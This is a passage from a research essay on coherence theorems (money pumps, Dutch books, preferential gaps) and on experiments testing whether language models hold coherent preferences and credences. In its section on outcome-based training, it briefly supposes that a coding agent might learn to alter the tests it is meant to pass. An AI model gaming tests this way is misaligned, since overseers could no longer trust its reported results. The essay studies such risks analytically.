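| Dutch book theorems | Agents with incoherent credences, or that don't conditionalize, can be led into a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

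Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they have premises that one can reject, so they aren't theorems. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. His case for the other three axioms therefore fails if completeness is false.

### The egg and the album

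Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot will make you prefer that pot. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. You may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg.

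No utility function can represent a gap, because it would have to assign the album the same value as the egg and the same value as the egg plus a dollar, even though you prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg.

The standard money pump against preferential gaps comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The options are the egg (A), the egg minus a dollar (A−), and the album (B). The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the others.

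1. The agent can take A, or go on to a second choice.
2. At the second choice, it can take B or A−.

The agent doesn't prefer A (the egg) to B, so it may pass up A. It doesn't prefer B to A− (the egg minus a dollar), so it may then take A−. If it does both, it ends up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have had the egg.

Nothing forces the agent to choose A−. Yudkowsky's pizza eater was glad to pay for the first swap, but this agent can take B at the second choice without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore suggests that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. The agent has turned down A, so it refuses A− and takes B. Likewise, the agent with the red ball has already given up fifteen blue balls, so it won't accept ten.

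Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between B and C. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, while the agent preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then be worse than A too. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than A, and would have taken A.

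The policy is therefore much easier to follow than resolute choice, which can require an agent to turn down an offer that it prefers at the time. The pizza eater would find the policy harder to follow, because after giving up a mushroom slice, they would have to refuse to buy one back for a penny, despite preferring that to keeping the onion slice.

When the trades are simple swaps and the agent can always keep what it has, it doesn't need foresight. If it preferred a forbidden offer to what it was holding, it would also prefer the option it had turned down, and the policy would already have stopped it from ending up with what it holds. But the agent does need to remember what it turned down, and a language model that judges each trade in a fresh context can't.

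### Do gaps last?

A commenter on Thornley's post accepts much of this and adds that agents with incomplete preferences start to look more like maximisers once they trade over time. The example suggests how this happens. After giving up the egg for the album, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar, just as it would if it preferred the album. Each option it turns down adds to the things it will later refuse.

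Still, the result depends on what the agent started with. If it had started with the album, it could have swapped the album for the egg minus a dollar without breaking the policy. Each series of choices fits some ranking, but no single ranking fits both. Someone who watched only one series might well take the agent for a maximiser.

The robot that stays in whichever room it starts in can be read in the same way. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* takes its choices to show that the rooms are equally valuable, because the proof concerns revealed preferences, those an observer can infer from an agent's choices. But the robot may have a gap between the kitchen and the study, neither preferring one nor valuing them equally, and still prefer a clean kitchen to a dirty one. Whether we call it coherent is partly a matter of definition. The prediction depends on whether the robot loses anything by its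 own standards, and an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid such losses.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists reject the view that rationality requires complete preferences even when no one can exploit the gaps. They require only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps could be filled without creating a contradiction. A person torn between the egg and the album meets this requirement.

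If Thornley is right, the threat of exploitation is no reason to expect advanced systems to lack gaps. His argument doesn't show that they will have them, though, because developers might remove the gaps by training a system to give everything a score.

### Whether language models have coherent preferences

The largest published test of the question has given coherence arguments some support. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

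To test transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles in each model's choices. If a model's three choices were independent coin flips, it would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate fell steeply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest. A single utility scale with some random noise also fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. These results are striking because nobody had set out to give the models a consistent ranking.

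The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in, and found that larger models answered the same comparison more consistently across different forms. But a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a gap in its preferences. To detect one, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's answer changed.

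Models answer differently when they can decline to choose. According to *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued human lives from different countries equally when it had a neutral option, and ranked the countries when it didn't. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends" when asking about their stated preferences. The share of responses that used one of these two answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. "Equal preference" is compatible with completeness, but "depends" could indicate a gap in the model's preferences, or it could be a sensible request for more detail.

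Consistency in rankings is also a weaker requirement than consistency in amounts. If a model judges that a customer would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that the customer would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. The judgements concerned a person's preferences rather than the model's own, but a shopping agent relies on such judgements.

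Greater capability doesn't always bring a model closer to expected utility theory. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. In one pair of questions:

- You receive $1,000, and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000.
- You receive $2,000, and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

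Both questions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first question and the gamble in the second. An expected-utility maximiser that cared only about the final sum would not do this.

On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models were more likely to make the mistakes people typically make. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, larger and newer models were more likely to be right. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power helped them find the right statistical answer.

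These models are old, and six questions is a small sample. The results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still be swayed by whether a gamble involves gains or losses. They suggest that coherent beliefs and coherent preferences can develop separately, so that evidence of one is poor evidence of the other.

### A ranking without a motive

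Even a perfectly consistent ranking might have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the ranking experiment with seven newer models, and a fitted utility scale predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each entry would fund.

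| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The third is harder to reconcile with the view that models are indifferent to consequences, since entries were worse when winning would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may have been a learned reaction to harmful requests.

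A model may also doubt that the sponsor exists, or treat the prize as irrelevant to writing a good essay. Even so, the experiment found real systems that have preferences a utility function describes well but don't noticeably work to satisfy them, which is roughly what Shah had argued was possible in principle.

### Whether mistakes point in one direction

If a capable system did pursue a wrong goal, its mistakes should tend to favour that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' mistakes are by running the same task many times and splitting the error into two parts:

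error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of its error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

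Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and safety questionnaires. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the less systematic its errors became, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. They concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

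*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that rarely fails could score close to 1 if its failures were random, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would score 0. In replies under the post, members of the "Hot Mess" team agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications, but they defended the result about longer tasks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experimental results could also be explained by something unrelated to the models themselves.

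The measure differs from coherence in the sense of Dutch books or money pumps. An agent could have a consistent goal, achieve it almost every time, and fail at random the rest of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how these models fail than about whether they have goals.

### Goals without a bookie

Reinforcement learning gives a simpler reason to expect goal-directed AI, one that doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the AI. A model attempts a task, the developers' software scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. A coding agent that keeps rewriting a function and changing it back will run out of time and fail its tests. Training will therefore make this behaviour rarer, even if no trader could have profited from it.

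Yudkowsky has defended coherence arguments on these grounds. A system could prefer going in circles, as Shah's recipe allows, but training that scores later outcomes would remove that preference. Such training would give the agent a reason to act as though only the final state matters, which the proof about the three rooms had to assume. Shah doesn't dispute this kind of argument. He has since written that people are likely to build goal-directed agents, and objects only to the claim that the theorems show this.

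Unlike exploitability arguments, the argument from training depends on what developers score, over how long a period, and how well the system learns to pursue it. Hägele and colleagues point out that a language model must be trained to act as an optimiser. They trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, they got better at identifying the target faster than they got better at reaching it reliably. The models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that the ability to pursue a goal comes automatically.

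It is also unclear how much a system trained on outcomes would come to care about outcomes in general. One critic of Yudkowsky's argument imagines a pretend stock market for teenagers who don't care about finishing with the most fake money and just want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. The reply was that such players soon run out of money, which leaves the trading to those who do want it. Training may work similarly, since it removes habits that lower the score, but it acts only on what affects the score. If developers score an agent on whether its code passes the tests by the end of a session, training has put no pressure on it to care about what happens the day after.

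Outcome-based training can also give a system the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe the targets in their tasks were well chosen, but they expect capable models to fail more systematically when developers reward the wrong thing, because a better-trained model will pursue the mistaken target more reliably. For example, a coding agent might learn to alter the tests it is meant to pass.

This kind of training also leaves some preferential gaps. Two programs that both pass the tests get the same score, so the agent has no reason to learn a preference between them or how much better one would have to be before the difference mattered.

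## What training rewards, and whether it selects for coherence

If training can give an agent goals without anyone exploiting the agent, it might also make the agent Bayesian in the same way, as long as coherent credences score better than incoherent ones. That depends on how developers score the model and which changes in the model we call updating.

### Three things called updating

A language model's answers can change in three ways:

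- During training, software changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.
- Within a context, the weights stay fixed, but the model's predictions change as more text arrives.
- When a user asks for a probability, the model may write "60%", and then write "80%" after the user adds some evidence.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts in-context learning with in-weights learning, which takes place during training.

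The theorems about updating fit in-context learning best. Lewis's bettor has to know how the agent will respond to each possible piece of evidence, and a model with fixed weights has a settled response to every context. A bettor with a copy of the model can try both "the barometer fell" and "the barometer didn't fall" before placing the first bet, which nobody can do with a person. *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew, 2019) distinguishes norms about how agents actually update, how they plan to update, and how they are disposed to update. The norm about dispositions suits a model because it applies whether or not the model endorses its own responses.

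The theorems don't apply well to changes in a model's weights. A bettor could trade with one version of a model and later with its successor, but Lewis's argument assumes an agent that learns one item from a known list and becomes certain of it. A round of training may leave the model unsure of what it has read, and may change its answers on unrelated subjects.

The theorems apply to a model's stated credences if somebody trades at them. But models usually choose their words at random, in proportion to the words' probabilities, so the same evidence can produce different credences. Suppose our agent with the barometer should move to 0.8 after a fall, but moves at random to either 0.7 or 0.9. Pettigrew proves that no bettor can guarantee a profit from an agent like this, because its earlier credences are a weighted average of the ones it might adopt. The betting argument therefore doesn't require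 a model to conditionalize if it chooses its answers this way.

### A coin and no bettor

Suppose a program generates sequences of coin tosses. For each sequence, it picks one of two coins with equal chance and tosses it many times. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model learns to predict each toss from the earlier tosses in the same sequence.

Of 1,000 sequences that begin with heads, about 800 come from the first coin and 200 from the second. The next toss is heads in about 640 of the 800 and 40 of the 200, or 680 in total. Conditionalization gives the same answer:

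0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Developers usually train such models on log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to what came next. After one head, the average loss depends on the model's forecast as follows.

| Forecast of another head | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 0.68 | 0.904 |
| 0.80 | 0.962 |
| 0.95 | 1.433 |

No other forecast does better than 0.68. In general, a predictor's average loss equals the Bayesian predictor's loss plus a penalty that is zero only when the two make the same predictions. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses this identity to explain why training pushes a model toward Bayesian prediction. The explanation doesn't require anyone to trade with the model, or the model to start with a prior about the coins.

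Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on only these two coins, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. They tested both on coins with a bias of 0.8 or 0.2. Over 256 tosses, the first transformer lost 2.293 bits less than the second, and the corresponding difference between two ideal Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits. A model can't memorise a forecast for every possible history of 256 tosses, so the transformer must have learned something more general.

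### Accuracy instead of money

Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximises the expected accuracy of an agent's credences, as calculated from the credences the agent holds before the evidence arrives.

As Pettigrew states the theorem, its main condition is that the accuracy measure is strictly proper, which means that someone with a credence of 0.68 must expect 0.68 to score better than any other number. Log loss and the Brier score both meet this condition. Absolute error doesn't, because if heads has a 68% chance, a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.32, while a forecast of 0.68 has an expected error of about 0.44. A developer who scored forecasts by absolute error would train the model to be certain.

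The accuracy argument can also be used to criticise the agent that moves at random to 0.7 or 0.9. By its earlier credences, the agent expects a Brier score of 0.17 after a fall, averaged over its two possible responses, which is worse than the 0.16 it would expect if it always moved to 0.8.

Greaves and Wallace use the agent's own credences to calculate expected accuracy, whereas a training loss depends on what actually happens in the data. An agent that was sure every coin had a bias of 0.8 would expect to do best by always forecasting 0.8. In training, this forecast would add 0.058 bits of unnecessary loss after one head, and the weights would change to reduce it. Training therefore puts pressure on a model's starting assumptions as well as on its updating. But this pressure makes the model accurate about the training data, which may differ from later data.

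### Approximately Bayesian

The idea that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference dates from around 2022, when Sang Michael Xie and colleagues suggested that a language model infers a hidden concept behind its prompt. Later experiments on data from known sources have mostly supported the idea. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reports that suitably trained transformers often match or come close to full Bayesian calculations on both real and synthetic data.

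A correct forecast of the next toss doesn't prove that a model has the right beliefs about the coin, since different beliefs can produce the same forecast. To check the beliefs themselves, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, had a trained model continue a sequence many times and recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence. For a model trained on coins of every bias and shown 5 heads in 32 tosses, the spread of these shares closely matched the Bayesian's uncertainty about the coin's bias.

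Training doesn't always reach the predictor with the lowest loss. If all the training sequences came from 50 coins, the best predictor would work out which of the 50 produced each sequence. In experiments that Aswadi and colleagues describe and reproduce, transformers trained on enough different tasks behave as though any task of that kind could come up, even though memorising the training tasks would give a lower training loss. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first generalise and then memorise as training continues. These transformers still behave roughly like Bayesians, but their starting assumptions depend on the number of tasks and on when training stops.

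Those assumptions can also be wrong for the situation. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on symbols that each stood for a pair of independent processes, then scrambled the symbols without signaling the change. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was still 2.309 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true source. For the Bayesian predictor with the same outdated assumptions, the gap was 2.299 bits. Both still modeled the new sequence as two independent processes.

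Log loss leaves some room for exploitation even on familiar data. For our two coins, the order of earlier tosses shouldn't matter, so the sequences heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads should both lead to a forecast of 0.68. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that log loss scores a model only on the order it sees, and doesn't directly penalise it for giving a different forecast in another order. It does penalise the model indirectly, since two different forecasts can't both be right. Large and persistent differences therefore raise the model's loss, but small ones raise it very little.

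Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.78 after seeing the tosses in one order and 0.58 after seeing them in the other. Its average loss is only about 0.034 bits higher than it should be. But a bettor who can choose the order can buy a bet that pays $1 on heads for $0.58 after one order and sell it for $0.78 after the other, making 20 cents. If training halves the gap, to 0.73 and 0.63, the bettor's profit falls by half but the extra loss falls by about three quarters, to 0.008 bits. As a model improves, removing the remaining differences reduces log loss by less and less, while a bettor can still make up for a small profit by raising the stakes.

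### Two authors and two prices

In the coin example, a bettor can profit only because the model falls short of the ideal predictor. Dragonevskiy proves that on some training data the ideal predictor is itself exploitable.

He imagines a body of text by two authors. Each is consistent, but the first always asserts a certain claim and the second always denies it. They write the same amount in different styles, and we can suppose the first is formal 70% of the time and the second 30%. A formal passage then has a 70% chance of being by the first author, so the predictor with the lowest log loss gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one.

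A bettor asks the model for a price in informal language and buys a $1 bet on the claim for $0.30, then asks in formal language and sells the same bet back for $0.70. The two bets cancel whether or not the claim is true, so the bettor keeps 40 cents, or 20 cents per dollar of total stake. Training a larger model on more text of the same kind would only bring its predictions closer to 0.3 and 0.7.

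One objection is that the model has made no mistake. Each number is a correct conditional probability, because in this text the style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that once the model is in use, the person asking the question chooses the style. That choice isn't evidence about the claim, and the bettor collects 40 cents however good the reasons for the two prices were. He describes the problem as a mismatch between simulating text, which log loss rewards, and answering questions, which users want. The prices have to match only across contexts that the developer has declared to mean the same thing, and log loss contains no information about which contexts those are.

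This reply seems right, but it also shows that 0.7 was a credence that the next words would assert the claim, not quite a credence in the claim itself. Someone who lets the model trade at 0.7 is using a forecast about what authors will write as a forecast about the world. The same model could, in principle, give 0.7 and 0.3 as its predictions of what the text will say and still have a single credence about who is right.

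Dragonevskiy's conclusion that only a training term that compares contexts can close the gap holds if the rest of the training stays the same, but developers can also change what they score. Suppose they ask about many claims whose truth they know, choose the style of each question at random, and score the answers against the truth. Style then carries no information about the right answer, so the best predictor ignores it and gives each claim the same probability in either style, even though no part of the score compares the styles directly.

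### Next-word predictors in a casino

Goldstein traces exploitability to the step where a model turns its probabilities into words. In his example, a model plays a casino game in which two claims, A and B, can't both be true. In three separate prompts, the casino asks the model for a fair price for a $100 bet on A, on B, and on "A or B". The model's probabilities for its possible answers reflect three hypotheses about how likely each claim is.

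| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, and so is their weighted average, but the prices from a model that always gives the likeliest answer are not. It will price A at $30, B at $40 and "A or B" at $30, because the second and third hypotheses both price "A or B" at $30 and together outweigh the first. The casino sells it the bets on A and B for $70 and buys the bet on "A or B" from it for $30. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the model loses $40. Choosing answers at random is worse, since the model may then give two prices for the same bet.

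Preferences can become inconsistent in the same way. If a model spreads its probability over several rankings of three options, its most likely answers to pairwise questions can form a cycle, as majority votes can. Within one context, the model can avoid such inconsistencies by using its earlier answers. For example, after giving $30 and $40, it can give $70 so that the answers add up.

The argument has two main assumptions. The first, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, is that the model's probabilities for answers to related questions fit together, as they do in the table. The second is that the model is uncertain which answer to give and gives no hypothesis a weight of 0.5 or more. He defends the second by pointing out that human text is varied, so a model that predicts it accurately must spread its probability over many continuations. He adds that developers often include a training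 term that discourages extreme predictions.

These are good reasons to expect uncertainty in a model trained only to predict text. But developers now usually train their models further by reinforcement learning. Goldstein sets this aside as irrelevant in a footnote, but it seems relevant to his second assumption. Suppose developers ask a model for the probability of A, find out whether A is true, and reward the model according to its Brier score. If A is true in 21% of such cases, the best policy is to answer "21%" every time. Answering "30%" would worsen the average score by 0.0081, so training would tend to remove that answer. The same process would lead the model to answer "25%" for B and "46%" for "A or B". Its prices would then be coherent across separate prompts, although it would still be producing one word at a time.

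Other rewards would leave the inconsistency in place or make it occur more reliably. A model that gets a point for every correct yes-or-no answer scores best by always giving the more likely answer, so reinforcement learning could teach it to deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B" every time. Exploitability therefore depends on the reward as well as the architecture, and the title of Goldstein's paper, *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, seems too strong.

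The evidence so far is indirect. Andrews reports that Nikhil Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes made a model's forecasts less exploitable, even though the reward didn't target consistency. He also reports a 2026 finding that models violate the axioms of expected-utility theory less when they reason for longer. Dragonevskiy found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, was close to certain of its answer to most of his yes-or-no questions, which is hard to reconcile with Goldstein's second assumption. But a model can be certain of its answers and still contradict itself, and none of these results shows that training removes exploitability entirely. A real model never reaches the best possible policy, and nobody can reward it on every question it might face.

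### Training against a trader

Developers can also penalise exploitability directly. Dragonevskiy did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The control runs trained the model only on correct answers to yes-or-no factual questions. The other runs added a penalty equal to the largest profit a trader could guarantee by combining two bets. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats, one asking for "yes" or "no" in Russian and the other for "true" or "false" in English.

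The penalty removed almost all of the incoherence between claims and their negations. On claims that the model had not seen in training, the typical guaranteed profit from betting on such a pair was 0.003 per dollar staked, versus 0.331 in the control runs. But two of the four runs collapsed. The model's credences became coherent but stopped tracking the truth, and its accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model had credence 0.5 in every claim, which no trader can exploit because its credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. In the other, it had extreme credences that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

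To fix this, he added a Brier penalty on claims he knew to be true or false. He also gave the trader's profit less weight in most runs, and from each run he kept the version of the model that did best on a separate set of questions. Eight of ten runs then met his standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Profit on negations, per dollar staked | Profit across formats, per dollar staked | Accuracy on new facts |
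|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts, Brier penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

The middle row bears most directly on whether ordinary training selects for coherence. Training on facts alone made the model far more accurate but no more coherent, although a model that knew every answer for certain would be coherent too. It even made the model's answers less coherent on a type of inference it hadn't trained on, such as concluding that A is higher than C because A is higher than B and B is higher than C.

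Dragonevskiy also trained the model with the Brier penalty but no trader. This cut the profit on negations to 0.118, since the penalty already pushes a true claim toward 1 and its negation toward 0. But it did not reduce the profit across formats, which was 0.137. So the trader seems to have caused the improvement across formats, where the two-author theorem leads us to expect problems.

In those experiments, the trader was given the logical relations between claims. Dragonevskiy then replaced it with a small neural network that had to learn them. The network divided its money among four genuine Dutch books and four decoys, in which the claims only looked related. It learned to put about 75% of its money on the genuine ones, up from about 50%, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as in the earlier experiments. This matters for using the method on ordinary text, where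 nobody has listed the logical connections in advance.

The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, but was less stable on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed, although four more runs with different settings did not. All these experiments used questions built from templates, so they show that a trader can train coherence into a model over a limited range of claims, but not that it would extend to everything the model might say.

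### Penalties without an answer key

Andrews proposes penalties that developers could calculate without knowing any correct answers. Developers would write related questions, put them to the model, and measure how far its answers are from any consistent set of beliefs or preferences. For beliefs, the penalty is the guaranteed profit of the best Dutch book against the model's answers, which a computer can find quickly when the questions have a manageable number of possible outcomes.

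For preferences, he uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about choices on a budget. Suppose a model has $5 to spend. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys one apple and two loaves. When the prices are reversed, it buys two apples and one loaf. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $4, so each choice implies that the model prefers the basket it bought to the other. No sensible utility function fits both choices. The conflict disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it costs at most 80% of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A third penalty tests whether one set of credences and one utility function can together explain how a model divides its money among bets.

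Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role within each set of questions, because it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing somebody else. Asking the same role a question in different words does test consistency. By this standard, the gap between 0.7 and 0.3 in Dragonevskiy's example is a fault if the two styles are just two ways of asking, but perhaps not if the developer has told the model to speak as each author in turn. The developer has to decide whether the styles are wordings or roles, since the theorems don't determine this.

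He also warns that coherence isn't enough, and proposes the penalties only as a supplement to other kinds of training. The collapsed runs illustrate why. A useless model that gave credence 0.5 to every claim and its negation would incur no penalty on those pairs.

None of the three penalties compares a model's answers before and after it receives evidence, so a model could avoid them all and still update badly. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a penalty on updating. Like Reflection, it requires a present forecast to equal the average of the forecasts expected later. Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although the only new text was its own answers. Penalizing this drift during training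 reduced it without making the model less accurate.

That penalty discourages changes of mind that the model could have predicted, but it doesn't teach a model how much to revise its forecast when a barometer falls. A more direct method is to train on examples of good updating. Andrews cites 2026 work by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, who trained language models to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian model. The language models became much better at applying Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

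## How coherent trained models have proved when tested

The experiments that trained language models to be coherent used small models. Most of the models people use have presumably had no such training, so tests of them show how much coherence ordinary training produces.

Before testing a model, researchers must decide what counts as its credence. They can read off the probabilities it gives to possible next words, infer a credence from its reasoning or internal activity, or ask it to write down a probability. These measurements can disagree, so each result depends on the method as well as the model.

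### Fourteen questions about a stock

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar reported a test of whether models' probabilities are coherent with one another at a single time. They sent 365,100 queries to 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. In each query, they gave a model a stock's returns over the last 60 trading days and asked for the probability of one event on the next day.

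They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked each question in a new session, so the model couldn't see its other answers, and required it to give its probability to four decimal places.

In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave these answers:

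- 0.4000 that the return would be negative, but by no more than one standard deviation
- 0.3833 that it would be positive or zero, but less than one standard deviation
- 0.8167 that it would fall in one or other of those ranges

The model's probabilities for the two narrow ranges add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy $1 bets on both narrow ranges from the model for about 78 cents, sell the model a $1 bet on the wide range for about 82 cents, and keep 3.3 cents whatever the stock did, or 1.1 cents per dollar of total stake.

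A bettor's average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, an agent with credence 0.502 in a claim and 0.502 in its negation would lose 0.002 per dollar to the bettor, and one with credence 0.7 in each would lose 0.2.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this correlation may come from memory of the outcomes, which would improve both scores, since several models learned from data that postdates the forecasts.

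The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025. It did better than the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 when every model ran on its provider's default reasoning settings. Andrews and Sarkar had picked it for closer study because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. It received about 95% of queries, so their findings about the wording of questions come from this one model.

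The model was more incoherent on questions with more logical connections between them. For example, the probability that stock A lands in a given range should equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B lands in each of four ranges. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of questions that completed a sum like this with sets of the same size that didn't. The complete sets raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.001 when they linked two stocks and by 0.002 when they linked two days. The second increase is as large as the average guaranteed profit on the original 14 questions.

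Irrelevant details had a bigger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. The two worst were remarks that the user felt optimistic about the stock and that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% also reduced coherence, and that detail lacks even the little information the other two arguably carry. Among relevant additions, listing how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but telling the model to do the counting itself reduced it.

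GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence seems to arise because the model makes a new estimate for each question and reaches estimates that don't fit together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one query, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Goldstein points out that a model may also quote two prices for one bet because it picks its words at random. That explains little of the incoherence here, since the model gave the same answer every time in 95% of cases when asked the same question five times.

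These tests measure the coherence of a model's responses, which may or may not match its beliefs. The model may never hold the credences 0.4000 and 0.8167 at the same time, and may produce each only when asked. But *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which compares models' stated beliefs with their decisions, points out that a decision maker can truthfully report credences that break the laws of probability. The difference doesn't matter to a bettor as long as the model trades at the prices it states.

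### Separate sessions and shared ones

If asking everything at once removes the incoherence, the trouble may lie between sessions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this in October 2026 with 30 sets of related questions about future events. They put each set to a model twice, once with a new session for every question and once in a single conversation. The models were Qwen 2.5 from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025 and Gemma 4 from 2026, and all three stated their probabilities in numbers. Here are some of Gemini's answers from separate sessions:

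| Event | Probability | Related event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028 | 50% | Someone who isn't a Democrat wins it | 55% |
| Russia holds 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends | 60% | Russia holds 75% or more of it | 80% |
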